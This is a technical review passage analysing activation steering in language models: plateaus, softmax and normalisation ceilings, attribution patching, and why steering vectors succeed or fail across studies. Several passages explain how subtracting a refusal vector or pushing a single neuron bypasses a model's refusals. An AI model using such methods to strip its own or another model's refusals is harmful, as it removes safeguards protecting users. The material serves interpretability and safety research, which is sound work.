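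This is an inference from the calculation, and none of the plateau experiments tested an attribution method. Nanda's comparison in GPT-2 Small partly fits it, because attribution patching did badly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. But Zhang and Wang found small errors for typical attention heads, so most single-head patches probably don't have this problem. A direct test would measure the plateau around each prompt and check whether attribution patching does worse where the plateau is wider.

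An experiment on Mistral-7B shows how much local sensitivity can differ from the effect of a full change. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) used gradients to find the 128 directions halfway through the network to which the model's loss was most sensitive. For each of 25 pairs of prompts, Bell then replaced part of the first prompt's state with the corresponding part of the second's.

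| Part replaced | KL divergence from first prompt's prediction | KL divergence from second prompt's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The 128 most sensitive directions | 0.03 | 10.4 |
| All the other directions | 5.91 | 0.59 |

Replacing the most sensitive directions had almost no effect, while replacing the rest moved the prediction most of the way to the second prompt's. A plateau could contribute to this, but so could the small size of the sensitive part, which has only 128 of the 4,096 dimensions and contains roughly a fifth of the distance between two typical states. Bell also estimated the sensitive directions from just 200 examples, too few to identify them reliably.

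### Weak steering vectors

Adding a steering vector αv to a state h also rotates it. If the two are at right angles, the rotation θ follows from

tan θ = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Adding a vector in a random direction that is a tenth as long as the state rotates the state by about 5.7 degrees, and a 20-degree rotation requires a vector about 36% as long. In Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment, random rotations had little effect up to about 40 degrees, so a weak vector in a random direction would stay well within that range.

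Contrastive steering vectors tend to break the plateau at smaller angles than random directions do. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered a neutral sentence towards feminine wording with a rotation of 20 degrees and towards poverty with one of 30 degrees. In an informal test on Qwen3-1.7B, an English-to-Mandarin vector began to affect the text at about the strength where the internal response rose above zero. At around 20 degrees, about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

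These examples suggest that a steering vector can fail because it is too weak to move the state off the plateau, though they don't show how often this happens. Most of the plateau experiments also changed one token's state near the start of the network, while researchers often steer in the middle layers and at many tokens. Steering in the middle leaves fewer layers to flatten the response, so the plateau should be less pronounced. When Janiak and colleagues blended states after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the curves were indeed smoother, but still had a clear jump near the middle.

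## What happens to the output as a steering vector is made stronger?

The effect of a very weak steering vector depends only on the gradient. If h is the unsteered state, M the metric and α a small steering strength, then

M(h + αv) − M(h) ≈ α v · ∇M(h)

This is the attribution patching formula with αv in place of the difference between the corrupted and clean values. Anything that brings the gradient close to zero, such as a saturated unit, an activation plateau or redundancy, therefore makes both weak steering and gradient attribution fail.

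The dot product can also be near zero when the gradient is large, if v is at right angles to it. The output is then sensitive to small changes in other directions but not along v, and saturation is not the cause of the small dot product.

At larger doses the two methods come apart, because the state moves to places where the slope is different. The exact effect adds up the slopes along the way:

M(h + αv) − M(h) = integral from t = 0 to α of v · ∇M(h + tv)

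In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use this idea to trace how a refusal vector works. They treat the steered and unsteered runs as the clean and corrupted runs, respectively, and average the gradients over ten evenly spaced steering strengths, ending at full strength. Their metric is the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token. The method is EAP-IG with steering strength as the path, so it can detect effects that appear only at higher strengths.

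### Pushing into a flat region and out of it

Suppose a steering vector changes the input x of a sigmoid unit, starting from x = 5, where the output is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066.

| Change in input | True change in output | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.987 | −0.066 |
| −5 | −0.493 | −0.033 |
| −1 | −0.011 | −0.007 |
| +1 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| +5 | +0.007 | +0.033 |
| +10 | +0.007 | +0.066 |

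Pushing the input further up can add at most 0.007 to the output, while pushing it down by 5 halves the output. The gradient doesn't show this asymmetry because it predicts equal and opposite effects for equal pushes up and down. A test with a very weak vector doesn't show it either.

Subtracting a vector is therefore worth trying when adding it has no effect. For example, adding a vector that promotes refusal can't increase refusals much on a prompt that the model already refuses almost every time, but subtracting it may well make the model comply.

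A sigmoid's curvature indicates which direction leads out of a flat end, because its sign differs between the two ends. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a second-order expansion of a sigmoid, which includes this curvature, to approximate how steering changes the probability that a feature is active. The expansion still underestimates large changes that start from a flat end, as does the one-step curvature correction to attribution patching. At x = 5, it predicts that a push of −5 lowers the output by 0.115, which is less than a quarter of the actual decrease.

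### Choosing features by gradient and checking them by steering

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI use gradient attribution and steering together to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Their sparse autoencoders typically have two million features, or latents, each with a direction d in the model's internal state. Testing every latent directly would take too much compute, so they estimate what would happen if a latent returned to its average level.

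Let L be the log-loss of a completion, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of L with respect to a. The estimated rise in the loss is

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A high score means the latent was unusually active and made the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the scores for a completion of the same prompt that didn't show the behaviour, and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences.

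They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of completions to analyze the first model and 148 for the second. They then steered with each of the 100 latents, suppressing it in the misbehaving model or adding it to a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the results.

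In both cases, more of these latents changed the behaviour than in a comparison set of 100 latents chosen by how much their activations differed between the two models. The same latent ranked first in both analyses. It activates on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the text provocative and aggressive. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Steering tests a latent by making a large change and measuring the resulting behaviour, so a latent that passes has a real effect even if its gradient score was inaccurate. But as with attribution patching, a latent whose effect is saturated may score near zero and never be tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the gradient estimate is "rather poor" on the plateau of a sigmoid and suggest integrated gradients as a refinement, but they used the plain gradient.

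The choice of prompts gives some protection against saturation in the final softmax. The model sometimes produced each type of completion, so it was probably not close to certain at every point where the two could diverge. This doesn't protect against saturation earlier in the network.

The method can miss latents for reasons other than saturation. A latent at its average level scores zero, even if increasing it would greatly change the behaviour. This is intentional, because the score is meant to identify what caused a particular completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest using the gradient alone to find latents that could steer the model. A latent may also score low if it and another latent can each produce the completion alone.

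They also steered with random latents to find the typical size of an effect. This is a useful baseline, but a random sample from two million latents could easily miss a few powerful ones.

### Why probabilities level off in a simple model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse stronger steering mathematically, using a much simpler model than a transformer. The tokens in its vocabulary are divided into separate concepts, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a prompt from its own concept than after a prompt from any other concept. The model gives each prompt a vector h and computes the logits as Wh, with no attention, MLPs or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities match the training data exactly.

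Steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv, so they are linear in α. If v is a difference of means, the probability of token z becomes

p(z) exp(α b(z)) / sum over all tokens y of p(y) exp(α b(y))

where p(z) is the unsteered probability. The number b(z), which we can call the token's boost, is its average log-probability after the target prompts minus its average log-probability after the contrasting ones. The boost is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

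For example, suppose the target concept has two tokens. After a prompt from an opposing concept, these tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, an unrelated concept has 0.05 in total, and the opposing concept has 0.90. After a prompt from the target concept, the two tokens have 0.60 and 0.30, and the unrelated and opposing concepts have 0.05 each. The table shows what happens when we steer the opposing prompt with v, the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

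| α | First target token | Second target token | Unrelated concept | Opposing concept | Target total | Log-odds of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 0.244 | 0.111 | 0.472 | 0.416 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.438 | 0.332 | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.770 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 6.6 |
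| 3 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.00002 | about 0 | 0.99998 | 10.7 |

At α = 1, steering gives exactly the probabilities that follow a target prompt. At larger values, it exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

The target concept's total probability follows a roughly sigmoidal curve. The output softmax makes it level off, since the simplified model has no hidden units that could saturate. Between α = 2 and α = 3, the probability rises by only 0.001, but the log-odds rise by about 4, almost as much as between α = 1 and α = 2.

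As steering gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its boost is above the average boost, weighted by the current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average, so the boost of every token except those with the highest boost eventually falls below it. In the example, the second target token peaks near α = 0.8 and then loses probability to the first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak earlier than those inside it. There may therefore be a useful range of strengths at which the target concept dominates but the output hasn't yet narrowed to one or two words.

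The unrelated concept's probability also rises at first, to about 0.11 near α = 0.5, and then falls to zero. The paper's commentary says that such concepts return to their unsteered probability, but this contradicts its own formula, in which the change approaches minus the starting probability, so the final probability is zero. Garreau, one of the paper's three authors, correctly describes the curve as a bump in slides on the same work.

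The cost of steering grows differently. For small α, the average loss on the training data rises by

½α² × (average variance of b(z))

where the variance for each prompt is over the model's next-token probabilities. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. A loss curve that is flat around α = 0 is therefore not a sign of saturation, just as a zero gradient of the KL divergence at the clean run is not.

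Doubling the strength of a very weak steering vector roughly doubles its effect on the target concept but quadruples the increase in loss. This relationship holds only when the strength is near zero. It also assumes that the model fits the data perfectly, so it doesn't show that steering must make a real model worse at every task.

### Layer normalisation sets a second limit

In a transformer, the logits can't keep growing in proportion to the steering strength α, because the model normalises the residual stream before computing them. Suppose the steering vector v is perpendicular to the original state h and equally long. Normalising the steered state h + αv to length 1 gives it a component of α/√(1 + α²) along v and 1/√(1 + α²) along h.

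The table also shows the effect on a logit difference in a model with no further layers. The state h alone contributes −6 on one prompt and +6 on another, and the direction v alone would contribute 8.

| α | Component along v | Component along h | Logit difference, first prompt | Logit difference, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
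| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Raising α from 3 to 10 barely increases the component along v, but removes most of the prompt's remaining contribution. On the second prompt, which already favoured the target answer, this increase also lowers the logit difference. The logit difference peaks at 10 when α is about 1.3, because further increases in α remove more of the prompt's support for the target answer than the vector adds.

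We can also understand the limit as a rotation. If v is perpendicular to h, no positive α can rotate the state by 90 degrees or more. *Angular Steering* (2025), which proposes rotating states directly, notes that vector addition always rotates them by less than 180 degrees.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to a full transformer when v is added at every position. They write the final residual stream as

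h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalised input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv eventually dominates, and the logits approach those the model would compute from v alone. The prompt then no longer affects the output.

In the simplified model, the target concept's probability approaches 1 as steering gets stronger. With normalisation, the logits approach finite values, so the target's probability may level off at any value. If the unembedding matrix maps v mostly to punctuation, very strong steering produces punctuation.

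There is good evidence that the direction of the state matters more than its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the internal states of seven models. The classifiers did about as well on normalised states as on the originals, but stayed near chance when given only the length. Ordinary steering also behaved much like a version that restored each state's original length after steering.

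But length does have some effect. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated states a long way towards the target and then made them 20% longer, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the steering effect hardly changed. They suggest that a longer state leaves more room for other information. Another possible reason is that what later layers add is smaller relative to a longer state.

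Normalisation can also weaken a vector at a particular layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers, and they traced the problem to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. Normalisation also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which can shrink some directions more than others, so this may not be an example of the large-α limit.

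### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. To estimate a concept's probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and used Gemma 3 12B to check whether the concept was present in each completion.

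The researchers plotted curves for the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most had the predicted shape, peaking at a lower α, while a few kept rising. The loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large positive and negative α, as expected from the argument about normalisation.

The curves for whole concepts were less regular. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the sigmoidal prediction "more often true than false" across their additional tests. Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy did. At some strengths, the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, and the output degenerated.

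As the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B more strongly towards evil, the measured probability of evil rose, dipped, and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed much of that rise.

Under the original instructions, any word related to the concept counted, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a score near 1 doesn't mean the steered text is usable. In a separate test, steering towards evil also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

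These results support the predicted shapes, but a sigmoidal curve is weak evidence about what produces it. The share of completions that contain a concept can't go below 0 or above 1, so almost any steadily increasing effect will flatten at both ends. An activation plateau could also delay the initial rise. In the simplified model, the output softmax is enough to produce the curve, but it may not be the only cause in a transformer.

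### How to tell the ceilings apart

If an effect levels off, the first step is to plot a logit difference or log-odds alongside the probability, and the second is to compare several prompts.

| Cause of the levelling-off | Probability | Logit difference | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output softmax | Close to 0 or 1 | Keeps changing | Logits still differ |
| Layer normalisation | Any level | Levels off | Outputs become the same |
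| Saturation in hidden layers | Any level | Levels off | Outputs may still differ |

Measuring the normalised component along v helps to separate the last two cases. If the logit difference stops changing when this component is only 0.3, normalisation of the steered state is unlikely to be the reason. If the component is 0.99, the normalised state can barely move any further, so the flat curve is not evidence of saturated hidden units.

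*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of vectors that reduce sycophancy, plots both the rate of sycophantic answers and the mean sycophancy logit at each strength. Longer generated text may have no single logit to plot, but researchers can compare the log-probabilities of two fixed continuations.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide the clearest example of a softmax ceiling. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements, some of which fit a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each prompt also contained up to 128 earlier answers that matched the persona. Over moderate strengths, the log-odds of a matching answer were well described by

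a × α + b + γN^(1−c)

where N is the number of earlier answers and a, b, c and γ are constants fitted to the data. The model's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98.

Steering therefore changed the log-odds in proportion to α, and the probability followed a sigmoid. With many earlier answers in the prompt, the probability was near its ceiling at every strength in this range, but the formula suggests that steering still changed the log-odds as much as before. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found nearly linear responses in the same model, with an R² above 0.97 for three of the five moral concepts it tested. So hidden layers don't always flatten the response at moderate steering strengths.

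In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, the linear relationship broke down at larger strengths. The probability of a matching answer drifted to 0.5, even with long prompts that had previously kept it near 1. A softmax ceiling can't explain this, because the log-odds were moving back towards zero.

Normalisation could explain it. "Yes" was the matching answer for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that ignored the prompt and always gave the same answer would match exactly half the time. Bigelow and colleagues don't test this explanation, but plotting the two groups separately would be an easy check. If the explanation is right, the matching probability should approach p for the "yes" group and 1 − p for the "no" group, where p is the model's probability of answering "yes" whatever the prompt.

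Testing a single strength can't distinguish these cases, and may not show whether one setting is easier to steer than another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) used vectors that induce or bypass refusal to steer models in ordinary chat and in an agent setting with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent setting was 0.067 times the chat effect at one strength and 1.108 times at another. For all five combinations of model and vector compared, this ratio could be above or below 1, depending on the strength.

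Pinto instead compares the strengths at which each curve reaches half of its maximum effect. In Gemma-3-12B, reaching that point in the agent setting took 62% of the strength needed in the chat setting. This measure separates a change in the strength needed from a change in the maximum effect, but it requires testing a wide range of strengths and checking that the text is still coherent.

Results from OLMo-2-7B show why the check matters. In the agent setting, the measured response to a refusal vector rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. A curve fitted to all the points put the half-maximum at 37, in the middle of this collapse. The fit suggested that the agent setting needed a much higher strength than chat, although the measured response had passed 0.5 at a lower strength.

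## Do steering vectors fail because of saturation?

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects, which hid large differences between prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each question has one answer that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and their metric was the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. They used difference-of-means steering vectors and varied the steering strength α from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to this logit difference as α changed, and used its slope as their measure of steerability.

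Slopes varied widely within each dataset. Every behaviour had some prompts with a negative slope, on which the vector worked against the intended behaviour, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the prompts. Other behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, mostly at α = 1. The metric moved the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

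If a vector caused only tiny random changes, half of them would be negative, so a state on a plateau could produce a share of 50% without the vector strongly reversing the behaviour. However, Tan and colleagues found that the slopes in some datasets formed two separate clusters, one of them negative. Saturation alone doesn't explain that, because it shrinks an effect without changing its sign. It could contribute indirectly if, for example, a vector raises the metric by 3 through one part of the network and lowers it by 1 through another. On prompts where only the first part is saturated, the total effect would be about −1.

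### Steering against prompting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with telling the same model to show each behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
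| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The average coherence score was also lower with steering (49.3) than with prompting (about 88). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The ranking of the categories is uncertain because personas reached higher peaks than personality traits in their experiment on steering strength.

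*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with 500 concepts. A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response full of the concept scored 0 if it ignored the instruction. On average, prompting scored 0.894 and difference-of-means steering scored 0.239. The best steering method, which trains its vectors, scored 0.543.

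These low scores probably didn't come from vectors that were too weak to leave a plateau. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half. They should usually have found a stronger setting if one brought out the concept and kept the text usable.

### Steering across models

Results on one model may not carry over to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of vector meant to replace worked examples in the prompt, using up to 36 models from 14 families. The tasks were simple, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. A function vector is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and researchers add it to the state for a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole state from a prompt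 with examples, and it replaces the state for a prompt without them.

The table shows how many model and task combinations recovered more than half, or more than 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | More than 50% recovered | More than 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

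The improvement from tuning function vectors fits the idea that some default strengths were too weak, and Da Silva and colleagues point out that these vectors can be short compared with the residual stream. But they also varied the number of attention heads, which may explain some of the improvement.

Task vectors are more informative about saturation because inserting one replaces the original state at that position, so a plateau around that state can't block the effect. Task vectors still fell short of 90% in nearly two thirds of cases, so this kind of intervention often fails for other reasons.

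Da Silva and colleagues also checked whether architectural differences, including the choice of activation function, explained which models failed, and found no pattern. If flat regions in a particular activation function were a major cause of failure, we might expect a pattern, although a comparison of models that differ in many other ways could easily miss it.

### Is there a threshold?

If a state starts on a plateau, a weak vector should do almost nothing, and the effect should rise sharply once α is large enough to reach the edge. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports this pattern for a single neuron in Qwen2.5-3B that affects refusals. Pushing the neuron by up to 10 units in either direction did not bypass refusal on any of 24 prompts. The effect began between 10 and 18 units, and a push of +50 bypassed refusal on 13 prompts.

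Counting refusals creates a threshold of its own, though, since a model goes on refusing until its preference for refusal has completely gone. The paper predicts that the effect should begin at

m = √(2L / |β|)

where L is the distance from the starting point to the boundary between refusing and complying, and β is the curvature of the response. This comes to about 9.7. The formula describes a smooth parabola, which reaches the boundary when ½|β|m² = L. A parabola has zero slope at its lowest point, like the GELU at the bottom of its dip, but no flat stretch around it. A gradient would miss the neuron's effect even without a plateau.

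Other curves have no visible threshold. Bigelow and colleagues' persona vectors changed the log-odds roughly in proportion to α at moderate strengths. Bas and Novak's trait scores rose at small strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. The lowest strength they tried was 1, so they could have missed a flat stretch below it. Pinto rejects a proportional response based on fitted curves, but those curves level off at a maximum, so they would bend even if the response was proportional at first.

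Measuring only the slope can hide a threshold. Suppose the metric is the same at six of Tan and colleagues' seven steering strengths and 3 higher at the seventh, α = 1.5. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.64, which is the same slope as for a response that rises steadily by that amount per unit of α.

Plateaus explain results from different depths less well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly sparse-autoencoder features had to be steered to produce an effect of a fixed size. In a model with 9 billion parameters, at a layer 86% of the way through the network, only 54 features produced an effect that large, and most features needed a strength above the highest tested. Plateaus build up over the layers after an intervention, so they should be weak this close to the output. Something else must make these features hard to steer. Perhaps too few layers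 remain to act on the change.

### Do adding and subtracting work differently?

Saturation also predicts that α and −α can have effects of very different sizes, since one may push a unit further into a flat region while the other pushes it out. Pushing the neuron in Qwen2.5-3B by −50 bypassed refusal on 4 prompts, compared with 13 for +50. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on questions about refusal, subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

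The output softmax alone could cause such an asymmetry. If a model already gives the refusing answer a probability of 0.9, raising the log-odds by 2 increases the probability to 0.985, while lowering them by 2 reduces it to 0.55. The fall is about four times as large as the rise, although the vector moves the log-odds equally in both directions. Ordinary curvature also makes adding and subtracting the vector have different effects if the slope at the starting point isn't zero.

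To test for saturation earlier in the network, researchers would need to compare how positive and negative steering change logit differences. Tan and colleagues measured logit differences for α on both sides of zero, but they fitted a single line through all of them, which averages out any asymmetry. Researchers could easily reuse such data by fitting one slope for positive α and another for negative α. If saturation is present, prompts that start near opposite ends of a curve should show opposite asymmetries.

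### Do prompts deep in a plateau resist steering?

Apparently nobody has measured the plateau around each prompt and compared its width with the effect of a steering vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it compares layers instead of prompts. At each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the state and divided the resulting change in the logits by the length of the added vector. If plateaus prevent steering, layers where these small vectors change the logits more should be easier to steer.

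More sensitive layers were harder to steer. In five families of prompts, including arithmetic and geography, the correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the steering effect ranged from −0.73 to −0.99.

However, this may mostly reflect depth. Steering worked best in late layers, where the residual stream tends to be longer. Because of normalisation, a push's effect depends on its length relative to the stream's, so dividing by the push's absolute length automatically gives longer states a lower sensitivity. Billa controlled for depth when testing a different predictor, but not this one. The result therefore doesn't support the plateau account, but plateaus could still explain why one prompt resists steering more than another at the same layer.

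### A direction that fits the behaviour badly

A vector may also fail because it points the wrong way. Braun and colleagues looked for signs of this in the training data. For each training question, they took the model's state after the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its state after the answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and they measured the cosine similarity between each difference and this vector.

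Suppose one dataset has the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Averaging the differences in either dataset gives the steering vector (1, 0). In the first dataset, each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with the vector, so the vector describes both questions well. In the second, the cosine is only 0.32, and most of the difference between the two answers lies in a direction that averaging cancels out.

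Datasets with better agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the gap between the two groups' average states along the vector was large relative to the spread within each group. In the least steerable datasets, the groups overlapped.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was

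(squared length of the steering vector) / (total variance within the two groups)

Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Across all the models, it remained 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

This is the best-supported account of why steering works for some behaviours and not others. It also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that mostly the same datasets were steerable in the two very different models they tested (a rank correlation of 0.77).

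Saturation may still explain part of this correlation. If all the individual differences have length 1, the length of their average equals their mean cosine with that average. A dataset with a mean cosine of 0.3 produces a vector a third as long as a dataset with a mean cosine of 0.9. At α = 1, the shorter vector moves the state a third as far, which may not be enough to leave a plateau. Bhattarai and Alhanai's predictor explicitly includes the vector's length. Unless researchers rescale all the vectors to the same length, they can't tell whether poor agreement gives the vector a bad direction or just makes it too short.

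*AXBENCH* partly addresses this, because Wu and colleagues rescaled their vectors and chose a strength for each concept. Difference-of-means steering still did badly, even though the same directions detected whether a text contained the concept with an average score of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions from a trained classifier scored 0.940 at detection but only 0.098 at steering. A direction can therefore separate two groups of states well without being useful for changing the output.

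Billa's main result suggests that a steering vector may fail because of its direction, without any saturation. The method applies the model's unembedding matrix to the state at an intermediate layer and measures how often the correct answer already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. A concept may be present in the state but not yet in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode, in which case its steering vector may have little effect.

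However, Billa measured the change in a token's probability. When that probability is near zero, it may change very little even if the log-odds change a lot, so steering may have had an effect at some of the layers where it appeared to do nothing.

### Is the behaviour not a straight direction?

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), goes further and attributes this unreliability to behaviours that the model often represents non-linearly, which a single fixed vector can't approximate well.

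Low separation can occur even when a behaviour is perfectly linear, because other features can contaminate the estimated steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial states in which the behaviour was a straight direction mixed with other features. Their predictor still varied, and it closely tracked how well the steering vector matched the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Poor agreement therefore doesn't establish that a steering vector failed because of saturation.

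That contamination is unlikely to be random noise in Braun and colleagues' data, because repeated samples of 200 to 500 training examples gave nearly identical vectors. It could be systematic if the examples consistently differ in something besides the intended behaviour.

Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to, because Bas and Novak measured the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread within each group. They also predicted the final trait score instead of the change that steering caused, so a behaviour that the model already showed strongly could score well even if its vector did nothing.

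### Training pairs that teach the wrong difference

Tan and colleagues found a systematic influence of this kind. In their multiple-choice format, the answer showing the behaviour could be option A or B, and in many datasets it could be "Yes" or "No". They balanced these possibilities in the training data so that the vector wouldn't learn to favour a letter or word. Even so, many vectors worked better for one option than the other.

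For example, suppose a vector raises the metric by 1 because of the behaviour, but also favours "Yes" over "No" by 2. The metric rises by 3 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when "No" does. If the questions are evenly divided, the effect is reversed on half of them, but the average effect is still +1. The slopes also form two clusters, as they did in some of the real datasets.

These biases explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. They explain consistent reversals much more directly than saturation does, because they predict which prompts will reverse.

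Adjusting the strength for each prompt can reduce the number of reversals without correcting the vector's direction. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) sample several strengths for each prompt and choose among them using the resulting logit differences. On one dataset, this raised the share of prompts that moved the right way by 30.6 percentage points, to 72.6%. Picking the best of several attempts would help with almost any cause of failure, so the improvement doesn't show that a fixed strength failed because of saturation.

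### Pushing too far and recovering later

Strong steering can fail because it produces states unlike those the model normally computes. In *AXBENCH*, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, whichever steering method was used. At earlier layers, the concept's presence rose and then fell, while at later layers it mostly kept rising. Bas and Novak also found that coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, approaching zero at the strongest settings.

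This is a different problem from a plateau around the starting state, where the vector would be too weak. But a plateau could make it worse if researchers have to steer so strongly that the text is damaged before the intended behaviour appears. Neither study measured how far the steered states were from normal ones, so the evidence that they were abnormal is mostly the poor quality of the output. Because of normalisation, very strong steering also erases the prompt, which could cause some of the same loss of relevance.

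In a long answer, a model can also recover after steering has worked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. Sometimes the model began on the wrong topic, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again with a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

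Much of the model's self-correction is a response to the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than it did under steering. So the model can correct itself without detecting a steering vector.

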